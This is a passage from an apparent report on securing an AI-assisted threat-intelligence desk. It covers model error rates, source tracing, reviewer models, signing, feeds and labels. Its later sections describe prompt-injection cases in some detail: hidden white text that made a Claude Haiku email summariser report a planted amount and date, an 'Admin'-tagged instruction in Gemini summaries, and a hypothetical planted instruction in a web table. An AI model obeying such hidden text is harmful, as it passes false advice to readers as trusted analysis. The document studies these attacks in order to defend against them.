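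Repeated tests delay updates, which can leave a known flaw in place. The desk can install an urgent connector fix the same day after a short test, since old connector code may be open to attack. A new drafting model can wait a week for the full set of tests.

### One supplier or several

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the agency can do with AI. Defense One reported that the CIA wants to spread its work among several vendors. Recent events supported Ellis's concern. Earlier in the year Anthropic had declined to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary then designated its products a "supply chain risk", and the president ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the move in court. Agencies can lose a supplier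 even when nobody has poisoned a model, and an agency that has to replace one quickly is likely to cut its tests short.

Having several suppliers can raise or lower the risk from a backdoor, depending on how the desk uses their models. If each of two suppliers independently has a 2% chance of delivering a compromised model in a given year, there is about a 4% chance that at least one model is compromised and a 0.04% chance that both are. A desk that divides its articles between the two models therefore has about a 4% chance of using a compromised one, compared with 2% if it had one supplier. If both models process every article and an analyst reviews any disagreement, an attacker generally has to compromise both.

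The chances of different models being compromised aren't fully independent. Developers train on much of the same public web, so one set of planted pages could reach several models. If a desk connects to all its suppliers through a single package such as LiteLLM, one compromised update would affect every model.

Each extra supplier also means another contract, set of permissions and round of tests. A large agency can manage several suppliers. Two is probably right for the example desk, since it already uses a second developer's model to check forms and to read samples that the main model refuses. That model should process some real items every day, so analysts know how well it works before they have to depend on it.

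## Checking a draft before it is released

The desk's briefing would contain mistakes even if every supplier were honest and nobody had planted anything. Some of these mistakes look the same as tampering, so whoever checks the draft has to look for both at once.

### Errors that need no attacker

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) left attackers out of their study because they thought ordinary errors were dangerous enough. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 read 350 published reports on 86 hacking groups and extract the group's name, the campaign's starting date, the software flaws the group exploited and its method of attack. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies with better results had mostly given models single sentences or paragraphs.

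Without any examples, the models named the right group 87% to 89% of the time. They found 87% to 90% of the flaws, but about 30% of the flaws they listed were wrong. Long reports often mention other groups and older attacks, which the models confused with the main group or attack. Fine-tuning usually made the results worse. For example, GPT-4o's score for group names fell from 87% to 68%.

Mezzi and colleagues also asked each question ten times with the models on their most predictable settings. The estimated range for the average score was at most two percentage points wide for extraction and six when the models answered from memory. Two points is small next to an error rate of three in ten, though the researchers call the results inconsistent. A steady average can still hide changes in individual answers, since a model may name a different flaw each day and get the same score.

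The last test by Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They could run it only on GPT-4o, which outputs the probability it assigns to each word. The usual measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. The average gap was 13 percentage points for methods of attack and 28 for software flaws. Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, so a desk that automatically accepted every answer with 90% confidence would probably be wrong more than one time in ten.

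Those models are now out of date. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM 5.2 on records of 45 malware samples running in a sandbox. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used older models but took its tasks from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts.

| Study | Task | Share of correct answers found | Share of reported answers that were correct |
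|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | Software flaws in published reports | 87–90% | 67–72% |
| Mezzi and colleagues | Methods of attack in published reports | 74–83% | 53–68% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini | Hacking techniques in articles | 18–23% | 28–35% |
| Vasan and colleagues | Hacking techniques in sandbox records | 73–89% | 59–72% |
| Vasan and colleagues | Indicators of compromise in sandbox records | 25–31% | 51–78% |

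The tasks are too different for the table to show a trend. The low figure for indicators looks worse than it is, because many of the missed indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by a single behaviour. But the models mostly reported values that looked malicious and overlooked ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had changed inside a legitimate program's folder, where malware authors often hide things.

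Newer models are better at only some tasks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of incident analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored over 80% on questions about how attackers ran their code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored below 65%. But on questions about how attackers first got in, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74%, higher than both newer models.

Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, improved small open models by using programs to check their answers during training. Their best model averaged 60.2 across 12 tests, up from 48.6. These models have at most 8 billion weights, so the scores are a poor guide to what a commercial model can do. The desk can use a similar check on drafts, because many CTI answers are standard identifiers. During training the program has the right answer to compare against, but at the desk it can only confirm that an identifier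 exists and has the right name beside it. That would have caught an error Chen and colleagues found, in which a model gave a real technique number with a different technique's name. It would not catch a real, correctly named technique that had nothing to do with the incident.

### How ordinary errors hide a planted one

Suppose the 12 items in the desk's briefing contain about 200 separate claims, and 5% are wrong for ordinary reasons. That is ten errors, and one planted claim would add another. If the ordinary errors are independent, their number will vary between about 4 and 16 on most days, so nobody could detect the planted claim by counting errors.

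Finding a planted claim doesn't reveal the attack. Chen and colleagues describe a model that reported the identifier of a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. An analyst who found a planted fingerprint would reasonably assume the model had made the same kind of mistake, correct it and move on. With ten innocent errors for every planted one, that assumption would be right about 90% of the time. But the planted error is likely to matter more than the others, because the attacker chose it.

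Reducing ordinary errors therefore improves security as well as quality. If only 0.5% of claims were wrong, the desk would expect one error in each briefing and would have time to find its cause.

### What the American standards can catch

American agencies already have rules for checking drafts that people write. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, contains nine standards of tradecraft. Several of its requirements are useful against a faulty machine draft:

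| Requirement | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, including possible deception | An unknown blog presented as established fact | A lie from a source with a good record |
| Use set terms for likelihood | A vague phrase such as "could well happen" | "Very likely" where the evidence supports only "likely" |
| Separate information from judgments | A model's guess written as an observed event | An invented event with a real citation |
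| Assess plausible alternatives | An attribution that ignores a possible false trail | A weak alternative added for form |
| Acknowledge significant contrary information | A claim that the next paragraph of its own source contradicts | Contrary material that never reached the draft |
| Explain changes from earlier analysis | A sudden switch in whom the agency blames | A false claim about a new subject |

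On the seven-step scale of likelihood, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so adding "very" can change the meaning a good deal without breaking the rules. Software can check that a draft uses the permitted terms and enforce the ban on putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But the directive doesn't define "high confidence", so no program can test whether the phrase is justified.

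A second ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. The citation should lead to the most original source available, which would show when five articles all repeat one blog post. Agencies also have to keep a record of any source that might change, such as a web page, for at least a year. Without that record, an attacker could edit the page after the report came out and make the analyst look careless.

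The citation rules are much weaker against omissions. Under these rules, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists of sources and should not add references merely to show how widely they searched. This keeps reports readable, but readers can't see what the author read and left out. In a crisis, agencies may also release a report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A false report of an emergency might therefore face the fewest checks before it reached readers.

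Both directives were written before analysts had generative AI. According to Federal News Network, a standard from December 2024 covers how agencies cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI. Citing the service is useful, but the reader still needs the document behind its answer. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's Michael Ellis said analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill from May 2026, has sections on analytic standards and on labelling AI outputs used for targeting.

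### From each sentence back to its source

These rules don't bind commercial CTI desks, but a desk can borrow them. The desk first checks each sentence in the draft against the original material. The drafting model must attach a supporting passage to every claim, and software confirms that the passage exists in the stored original. An analyst then reads the surrounding text in the original, because an accurate quotation can mislead when taken out of context.

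Vasan and colleagues recommend something similar after asking models to turn findings about an intrusion into a standard file. Part of the task was to connect each piece of software to the techniques the attackers used it for. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found all 38 correct connections, but GPT-5.5 listed 67 in total and GLM 5.2 listed 73. Every file was valid, so a format check would not have caught any of the false connections.

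One item in today's briefing covers a ransomware group that exploits a flaw in a file-transfer program. The drafting model wrote the item from five inputs: the software vendor's notice, a security company's blog post, two news articles and a sandbox record.

| Sentence in the draft | What the analyst finds in the originals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The group began using the flaw on November 3. | The vendor announced the flaw on November 3. The blog dates the first attack to November 9. | The analyst corrects the date. |
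| Three sources link the attacks to the group. | Both news articles rely on the blog. | "Three sources link" becomes "one company links". |
| The malware contacts a certain server. | The sandbox record contains the same address. | The sentence stays. |
| The group is very likely to attack hospitals next. | The blog's author thinks it "may" do so and gives no evidence. | The analyst deletes the sentence. |
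| The vendor's fix stops the attack. | The vendor's notice makes this claim. | The sentence stays for now. |

Software would have accepted the first sentence because November 3 appears in a source. It took a person to notice that the date belonged to a different event. The exaggeration in the sentence about hospitals might be the model's own error or the result of a planted instruction. The analyst can remove the sentence without knowing which, but should record it in case the same exaggeration appears again.

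This check can't show whether a source is lying. The desk relies on its earlier provenance work to guard against that, and the words "one company" at least let readers see how little evidence supports the claim.

### From the inputs to what the draft left out

An analyst could trace every sentence in a draft to its source and still release a misleading item, because tracing does not detect omissions. In the log experiments, most corrupted summaries left out the attack. The second check therefore starts from the inputs.

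For the ransomware item, ordinary software searches the originals of all 400 inputs for the group's known names, the file-transfer program, the flaw's number and the server address. It has to search the originals because a model's notes may already lack the important line. The search finds nine inputs. The drafting model used five of them, so the analyst reads the other four:

- a third news article based on the blog
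- an article about an older flaw in the same program
- an email from a partner reporting a break-in on a server where staff had already installed the fix
- a log excerpt, filed as unrelated, that shows another partner's machine contacting the server on November 6

The first two inputs add nothing. The email contradicts the sentence about the fix, which passed the first check because the vendor did make that claim. The log excerpt suggests the attacks began at least three days before the blog's date. The analyst rewrites both sentences and asks why the pipeline left these inputs out. The partner's email may also restrict who can receive the item, so the analyst asks the partner for permission to share the finding.

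A search won't find an input that uses none of the expected words, so the desk also takes a random sample of 20 of the roughly 340 inputs that left no trace in the briefing. The chance that this sample includes one particular suppressed input is about 6%, but if an attacker has suppressed 30 inputs, the chance of picking at least one is about 85%. Random sampling is useful for finding a broad failure, and the item-by-item search is better for finding a single missing fact, but neither can find information the desk never collected.

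The analyst should read the unused inputs before reading the draft, and write down what they show in a sentence or two. A fluent draft makes its selection of facts feel natural, and it's easier to notice that the draft omits a break-in if the analyst has just read about it.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

The agencies' public assurances depend on people catching the models' errors. In June 2026 an article in the CIA's journal argued that an analyst under time pressure may accept generated text uncritically, and that the analyst's job shifts from making sense of the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it. It proposed marking which parts of a report came from AI and recording the prompts. The article was written by someone who knows the profession, but it reports no experiment.

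There is experimental evidence from other fields for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Checking each sentence of a draft against its source also takes more effort than approving it with one click.

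*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Each of the desk's two checks addresses one of these mistakes. The paper also notes that explanations can make over-reliance worse, although they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A link to the exact passage should therefore help more than a model-written defence of the conclusion.

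Training and experience seem to matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy examples, the West Point participants followed it significantly less often than the public did. But spotting a wrong answer to an easy question is much simpler than finding one bad claim among 200. The studies of fake CTI also suggested that readers can't rely on style to recognise a false report.

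The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the best reason for optimism about human review. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check anything, or experts on tasks unlike their real work. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The people in these studies were not intelligence analysts, but an analyst checking a draft on a subject they cover every day is more like the experts doing their own work.

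Review can therefore work, but only if the organisation ensures that analysts have enough time to open the sources and access to the originals, including those from partners. Research on the effects of time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on machines and others in which it reduced it. But regardless of how time pressure affects reliance, nobody can check 200 claims in 20 minutes. Access matters because someone who sees only the draft and a list of titles can't do either check.

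Analysts who check drafts also need the authority to hold them back. An analyst who needs a manager's permission to hold back an item, but not to release it, will release more doubtful items. This is a judgment about organisations, which these experiments didn't test. The desk can check whether analysts really have this authority by counting how often they use it. If nobody has held back an item in six months, either the drafts are unusually good or the approval has become a formality.

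Stuck on Suggestions also describes a way to measure over-reliance by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. The desk's analysts already write down their view of the unused inputs before reading the draft, so the desk can compare that view with what they approve.

### A second model as reviewer

Analysts are short of time, so a desk will want a model to review the draft first. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" are meant to do something like this. Chen and colleagues report that a model scoring the quality of threat reports agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. They had twice adjusted the model's instructions using experts' comments on about 100 articles, so agreement on new articles could be lower. They also didn't test the model on text written to mislead it.

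If the reviewing model reads the same passages as the drafting model, a planted sentence can mislead both. Suppose a web article contains a note that its attribution has already passed an expert review. The drafting model drops the word "possibly" from the attribution, and the reviewing model reads the note and approves the change. The analyst sees that the two models agree and becomes more confident in the error. Showing the reviewing model the drafting model's reasoning makes this worse, because that reasoning may repeat the planted claim in the drafting model's own words.

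Another developer's model may share weaknesses with the model that wrote the draft, which limits its value as a check. In the study by Vasan and colleagues, three models from different developers all missed the evidence of masquerading (malware disguising itself as something legitimate) in 21 malware reports. For ten techniques, every model both overlooked real cases and reported false ones.

The reviewing model is more independent if it also reads different material and answers a different question. The desk gives it one original document, without the draft, and asks it to list the main claims. Ordinary software then compares that list with the draft, and any claim without a match goes to an analyst. *Trusting the Tool* tests a related method on models that look for vulnerabilities in code, in which the model must commit to a view before it sees another tool's verdict.

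In a separate session, the reviewing model reads one claim from the draft with one source and chooses between "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned". The software uses these answers only to add warnings. It never removes a claim from the analyst's list because the reviewer approved it, so an attacker who tricks the reviewer into wrongly approving a claim only prevents a warning. An attacker could also cause false warnings to waste time, but the analyst would quickly notice which document caused them.

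A reviewing model can detect a lie in a trusted source only if it has other evidence, such as a partner's logs or a database of known malicious files. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's analysts use VirusTotal this way to check technical details.

### Claims that always need a person

Software can clear a claim by itself when the claim copies a value from a record the desk made, such as a server address from the sandbox. A match with somebody else's article isn't enough, as the wrong date in the ransomware item shows. Some claims need an analyst's decision however many automatic checks they pass:

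- **Who carried out an attack.** In the tests by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini scored 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy when explaining an incident's cause, but 3.7 when describing the group behind it.
- **Anything that tells readers they are safe.** This includes claims that a fix works, that an alert is false or that nobody has exploited a flaw. A reader who believes one of these may stop looking.
- **How likely or serious something is.** Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, tested eight models on assigning threat levels. Even after fine-tuning, they scored only 0.40 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
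- **A change from what the desk reported before.** The analyst has to identify the new evidence and write the explanation.
- **Whether a detail would identify a victim.** When Vasan and colleagues told models to keep a report useful, all three left in the same three internal addresses belonging to the victim. When told to protect privacy, GPT-5.5 removed 50 values that identified nobody.
- **An instruction to block or shut something down.** A mistake here can interrupt a legitimate business within minutes.

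The workload is large but manageable for two analysts. If software clears 60 of the 200 claims, analysts have to check the other 140. The searches for omitted material add about 48 unused inputs, four for each briefing item, and the random sample adds 20. At two minutes each, these 208 checks take about seven hours, or three and a half hours per analyst.

If only one analyst is available that morning, the desk should send six items instead of rushing through twelve. The other six wait until the next day, unless one is urgent enough to replace an item in the first six.

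## Protecting a briefing after it is approved

If analysts approve a briefing at 2 p.m. and the mailing software sends it at 4 p.m., anyone who can edit the stored file in between can change a claim that has already passed every check. The text can also change after it is sent, because some readers will translate it, shorten it or ask an AI assistant what it contains.

### Where the text can still change

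| Step after approval | What can go wrong | What the desk does |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Someone edits the file | Records the file's fingerprint at approval and sends only a file that matches |
| Template | An update drops a field, such as the source's name | Applies the template first, so that analysts approve the finished page |
| Scheduled mailing | The software sends an old file or uses an altered list of recipients | Checks the version number and has a second person approve changes to the list |
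| Translation | "Very likely" becomes "certainly" | Prints the percentage range beside the phrase |
| Automatic shortening | A phone or mail program cuts off a caveat | Puts the caveat at the start of the sentence |
| The reader's AI assistant | Hidden text or an ordinary error changes the summary | Removes hidden text and supplies its own short summary |

If software formats a briefing after analysts have approved the plain text, a faulty template could remove the word "unconfirmed" from every item, and nobody at the desk would see the altered version.

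Translation and shortening can damage a briefing even without an attacker. In the ransomware item, an analyst changed "three sources link" to "one company links". A program that shortens the sentence to "attacks linked to ransomware group" undoes that correction. The attribution is more likely to be kept if the sentence starts with "One company says".

### How hidden text changed an email summary

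Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an experiment by X-Labs, the research team of the security company Forcepoint. The team built a Microsoft Outlook add-in that sent an email's headers and body as one block of text to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model's only instructions were that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email.

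The researchers wrote an ordinary business email and a second version with an extra passage in white, size-zero text. The passage contained a different amount and date, and an instruction to the model not to mention the passage or the visible text. A reader in Outlook saw 537 characters, while the model also received the 472 hidden ones. The only visible difference was extra white space above the sign-off. The team set its criteria in advance and ran each version ten times.

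| What the summary contained | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The person named in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline, August 21 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The planted amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The planted date, September 3 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The planted amount was more than five times the real one. None of the altered summaries mixed the two sets of facts, so the reader had no contradiction to notice.

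The ten successes are weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be, because the team set the model to its most predictable setting, which made the runs close to one run repeated. The team also tested only one email on one model, without any defences, and Gibney's own write-up calls the test system the most vulnerable way to build a summariser. The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that the attack works reliably in production conditions, which ReversingLabs, a software-security company, attributes to Gibney.

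A similar attack has worked on a commercial product, though. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays for such reports. The attacker hid an instruction inside a tag labelled "Admin" in an email. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised, with a telephone number to call. Google replied that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no real attacks of this kind, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes the same kind of manipulation of Microsoft Copilot's summaries in Outlook and Teams.

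Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that the security company Sublime Security found invisible text in phishing emails, intended to make AI filters classify them as safe. Steve Wilson, who leads an AI security project at the nonprofit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that he had not seen evidence of prompt injection as a routine, large-scale email attack.

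Readers of a threat briefing may be easier to fool than most, because a sudden security warning that would look odd in the summary of an invoice is what a security chief expects in the summary of a briefing.

### From a web page to the reader's assistant

Suppose an analyst copies a table of affected software versions from a web article into the briefing. The table contains an invisible instruction for any assistant that summarises the page to say that the flaw affects only old versions and readers need not act. The analyst sees a correct table and approves it. The next morning, a security chief asks an assistant for the main points, and the assistant presents the planted advice as the desk's own.

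The attacker in this example never had access to the desk or the security chief's mailbox. Figueroa warns that newsletters and automated emails can carry hidden instructions to thousands of readers, and a daily briefing is much like a newsletter. There appears to be no public case of hidden text passing through an intelligence briefing this way, but the Forcepoint and Gemini cases show that the last step can work.

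Automated mailing makes it easier for hidden text to reach recipients. Gibney found that when a person pastes text into a new message, Outlook removes styling that hides elements, but that the styling survives when software sends the email. A desk that switches from having an analyst forward briefings to scheduled mailing, as customers of Microsoft's briefing agent can, may therefore lose that protection without realizing it. If ten of the 40 recipients read only their assistants' summaries, all ten could receive the wrong advice even though the desk's own copy looks correct.

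The desk prevents this by rebuilding the briefing before approval:

1. Software extracts the visible words from each item, discards all formatting and invisible characters, and puts the words into the desk's own template.
2. It removes remote content, such as images that a mail program would load from the web. Someone else could change such an image after approval, and EchoLeak used an image address to carry data out.
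3. It renders the finished page as a picture, reads the words back from the picture, and compares them with the words in the file. Any word that appears only in the file stops the release.

This comparison would have caught Forcepoint's email, since nearly half the text was missing from the screen. It also doesn't require deciding whether a sentence is malicious. Wilson argues that arbitrary prompt injection is hard to detect, but that text hidden from a human reader is much easier to detect.

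Some of the defences that Figueroa proposes for ordinary email are poorly suited to CTI briefings. One is to flag or suppress summaries that contain web addresses, phone numbers or urgent security language, which would catch nearly every useful summary of a briefing.

Plain rendering does not remove visible instructions, so the desk still describes planted text instead of quoting it. The desk also cannot control what else is in a reader's mailbox. If a security chief asks an assistant for "today's threats", the assistant may read an attacker's email along with the briefing and mix the two in its answer. A summary of about 100 words at the top of the briefing, checked by an analyst, gives readers less reason to ask an assistant.

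### How one indicator becomes a rule at 40 organisations

Mistakes spread faster in the desk's indicator feed because no human reads it. The feed uses STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between programs. TAXII is the companion standard for sending it. OASIS maintains both standards and published the current versions in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

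A STIX indicator is a set of labelled fields. The field containing the address or file to look for is only one of them, and OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines several others that affect how far a recipient can trust the entry:

| Field | What it records | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which indicator this is, across all versions | Anyone who republishes an altered copy must give it a new identifier |
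| Creator | Who made the indicator | Optional, so the creator can stay anonymous |
| Confidence | The creator's confidence that the data is correct, from 0 to 100 | Optional, and "unspecified" if missing |
| Time modified | Which version is the latest | The standard has no rule for two different entries with the same identifier and time |
| Revoked | The creator no longer considers the indicator valid | The standard leaves it to each recipient's software to decide what happens next |

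The recipient's software fetches the feed, perhaps every hour, and checks each entry against a rule somebody wrote months earlier, such as "block every domain with a confidence above 70". If the entry qualifies, the firewall starts blocking it. One approval at the desk can therefore change the networks of 40 organisations without a second person checking the entry.

In March 2026 this kind of automation blocked part of Microsoft's Office service for some customers of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to the company's incident report, *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026), its software misclassified a domain as a phishing site for three hours and 42 minutes. The domain was an alias for an address that delivers Office content, so requests for that content could fail. Wrong verdicts from several outside intelligence feeds caused the error. Agreement between the feeds did not prevent it, perhaps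 because they shared an origin, although the report does not say so.

Similar errors are common enough to plan for. Security Boulevard's *An IOC Carol* (2024) describes a feed of 11 addresses, six of which were harmless and produced 26,974 false alarms. Five feeds had listed an address belonging to Cisco's Umbrella security service. TCG's *Reputational Denial of Service* recounts how a community blocklist wrongly labelled a government agency's website as a tool for stealing cryptocurrency. Other security products reused the list, so their users could not reach the site. Neither source blames an attacker, but an attacker could try to make a service unreachable in the same way.

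For the example desk, suppose 30 of the 40 recipients block automatically and the other ten only raise an alert. A false indicator contains a shared address behind an online office service that 200 people at each organisation use. If the block lasts as long as Palo Alto's and each person loses a quarter of that time, the 30 organisations lose 5,550 working hours (30 × 200 × 3.7 × 0.25). At $60 an hour, that is $333,000, though the harm at a hospital might be more serious than lost working time.

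Suppose that holding an indicator for an extra hour of checking adds $1,000 of risk, on average, for the same organisations. The delay is then worth it if the check would find an error in more than about one in 330 such indicators. Most false indicators cost far less because hardly anybody uses the address, so the desk should concentrate its extra checks on addresses that many legitimate users need.

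A list of well-known websites is a poor way to find legitimate addresses among new indicators. Palo Alto's blocked domain was a long technical alias for a familiar service, and few people would recognise it. The desk's software should also look up the aliases of the services its recipients use and compare new indicators with those. It should then count how many partner machines already contact the address. If thousands do at every partner, the address is probably legitimate. If it is malicious, the desk should treat it as an emergency and do more than list it in a feed.

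Every indicator also needs an expiry date, because attackers abandon addresses and new customers take them over. The desk might allow seven days for an IP address and 30 for a domain, and renew an entry only if there is new evidence. A file's fingerprint can stay much longer, since it always identifies the same file. But if expiry periods are short, an attacker can wait for a block to lapse before using a server again.

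If the desk leaves out the expiry date, the recipient's software may set one. Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence*, the documentation for a product that receives such feeds, describes how an indicator expires at its end date, when it is revoked or, if it has no end date, after a default period. Only an indicator's creator may revoke it, so the desk can't revoke an altered copy that a recipient has republished under a new identifier. If that copy keeps the expiry date, the block may still end on time.

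Revocation is also permanent. An intruder who gained control of the feed could revoke every genuine indicator at once, and the desk would have to reissue them all under new identifiers. The feed software should therefore hold any revocation of more than a few indicators until a second analyst confirms it.

### What a signature proves

Software signs a briefing digitally by computing the file's fingerprint and combining it with a private key, a secret number the desk holds. A recipient's software checks the result with a matching public key, which the desk can give to anyone. If even one character of the file has changed, the check fails.

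A valid signature proves that someone with the desk's private key released the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the briefing is accurate, because a briefing that contains a planted claim or a hidden instruction can also have a valid signature.

If the mailing software can use the desk's signing key on whatever it sends, an intruder who controls that software can release a forged briefing with a genuine signature. The desk should keep the key on a separate machine, which no model needs to access. That machine should sign a file only if the file's fingerprint matches that of the version an analyst approved.

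Recipients should require similar proof for the feed. The creator field in a STIX indicator is ordinary text that anyone can copy, so the rule that only the creator may issue a new version doesn't stop a forger. The recipient's software should accept the desk's indicators only if the desk has signed them or they arrive over a connection that verifies the desk's identity. If the software receives two different entries with the same identifier and timestamp, it should stop using both and raise an alert.

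A briefing's signature stays valid after the briefing is replaced, so an attacker can resend the old version and it will pass every signature check. For example, version 1 might state that a vendor's fix stops an attack, and the desk might issue version 2 after a partner reports a break-in on a server that had the fix. To help recipients spot an old version, the desk puts the date and version number inside the signed text and lists the current version on a page they can check. Numbering briefings consecutively also helps, because a reader who receives briefings 212 and 214 knows that one is missing.

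A translation or summary is a new file, so the original signature doesn't cover it. A translator can sign the translation and name the version it came from. In STIX, an altered indicator similarly gets a new identifier and, preferably, a link to the original. An assistant's summary usually has neither a signature nor a link to the original, so a reader should open the signed briefing before shutting down a server.

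The desk should keep the signed copy of every released briefing in its archive and check the signature before the drafting model uses the briefing as background. That would expose an insider who edited an old report to influence new ones.

### A second channel for urgent warnings

An urgent email can arrive late, end up in a spam folder or reach its reader as a misleading summary. The desk also telephones the reader about the few warnings that can't wait.

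State agencies already report by voice when writing is too slow. In May 2024, the director of NGA, the imagery agency, described an operations centre that gives verbal notifications within seconds or minutes and delivers its written analysis later the same night. The centre does this for speed, but a separate channel also hinders an attacker who controls only the email.

The desk's analyst calls the recipient on a phone number already on file, gives the briefing's number and version, and asks them to open the signed copy. A recipient who doubts the call should ring back on a number from their own records, never one from an email or its summary, because the planted warning in the Gemini case included a phone number.

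At three minutes each, 40 calls would take one person two hours or four people half an hour. That is manageable a few times a year, but recipients would learn to ignore the calls if they came more often.

### Labels for AI-produced intelligence

Signatures identify who released a report, but readers may also want to know how much of it a machine produced. Since January 2025, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required American agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when an agency's AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can leave out the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Staff remain responsible for the analysis either way.

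The labelling rule might not cover a paragraph from a free chatbot. Apart from one section on risk management, the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. The separate standard on citing AI services might still require a reference.

NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label is the best-documented example in use. The agency would not give Breaking Defense a picture of the label or its full text for publication, so outsiders can't judge how clear it is. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, suggested that the agency was the first in American intelligence to use such a label routinely.

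NGA will probably need the label more often. Its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that the data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). In May 2026 she was finalising a plan for NGA to become "an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). It is unclear whether the plan changes the label.

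The main argument for labels is that readers can't judge machine-written analysis by its style. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that these models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may then spread by sharing their work. A label at least prompts a reader to ask who checked the conclusion. If a model later proves faulty, labels also help an agency find every report that used it.

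Allies may need more detail than a single warning. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said sharing AI-processed data raises questions about whose model produced it, what data trained the model, and which assumptions and confidence threshold applied. An ally that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether "no vehicles detected" means the road was empty or the model found possible vehicles that scored below the threshold.

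However, a label doesn't show whether a report is true, and readers will stop noticing labels once software is used in almost every report. "Substantially influenced" is also hard to apply. A model that chose which 60 of 400 items a person read has greatly influenced the report, even if the person wrote every word. Readers might also dismiss a sound warning because a machine drafted it, or trust an unlabelled report too much. West Midlands Police's report on the football match would have gone out unlabelled, because the force's chief believed nobody had used AI.

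Detailed labels could also help an adversary. Someone who learns which model reads an agency's material can test planted text on that model, so the security exception in ODNI's directive is reasonable. An agency can keep the model's name and version in its own records and print only the tasks the model performed on the label.

On balance, labels are worth having if they describe the human checks as well as the machine's work. The ransomware item might carry the line "AI drafted; analyst checked every claim against its source; translation not reviewed". A reader of the translation would then know to compare an important sentence with the original. Ordinary software should write that line from the pipeline's records, because a drafting model has no reliable information about what happened to its text after drafting.

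## Testing the pipeline and handling a compromised report

The reliability of a label that describes human checks depends on how well those checks work, and the desk won't know that until it tries to get something false past them. A hostile item has to get through the collection software, the search and an analyst as well as the model, so the desk tests the whole pipeline. It plants harmless items of its own in each input and follows them to a reader.

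### Following a planted item to the reader

For one test, the desk might invent a hacking group with a unique name, register a domain for it, and publish a web page with a false claim about both. Software can then look for the name at every stage of the pipeline. The desk owns the domain, so blocking it would harm nobody. The desk can put similar markers in a browser label, a harmless script and an email from a partner who has agreed to help.

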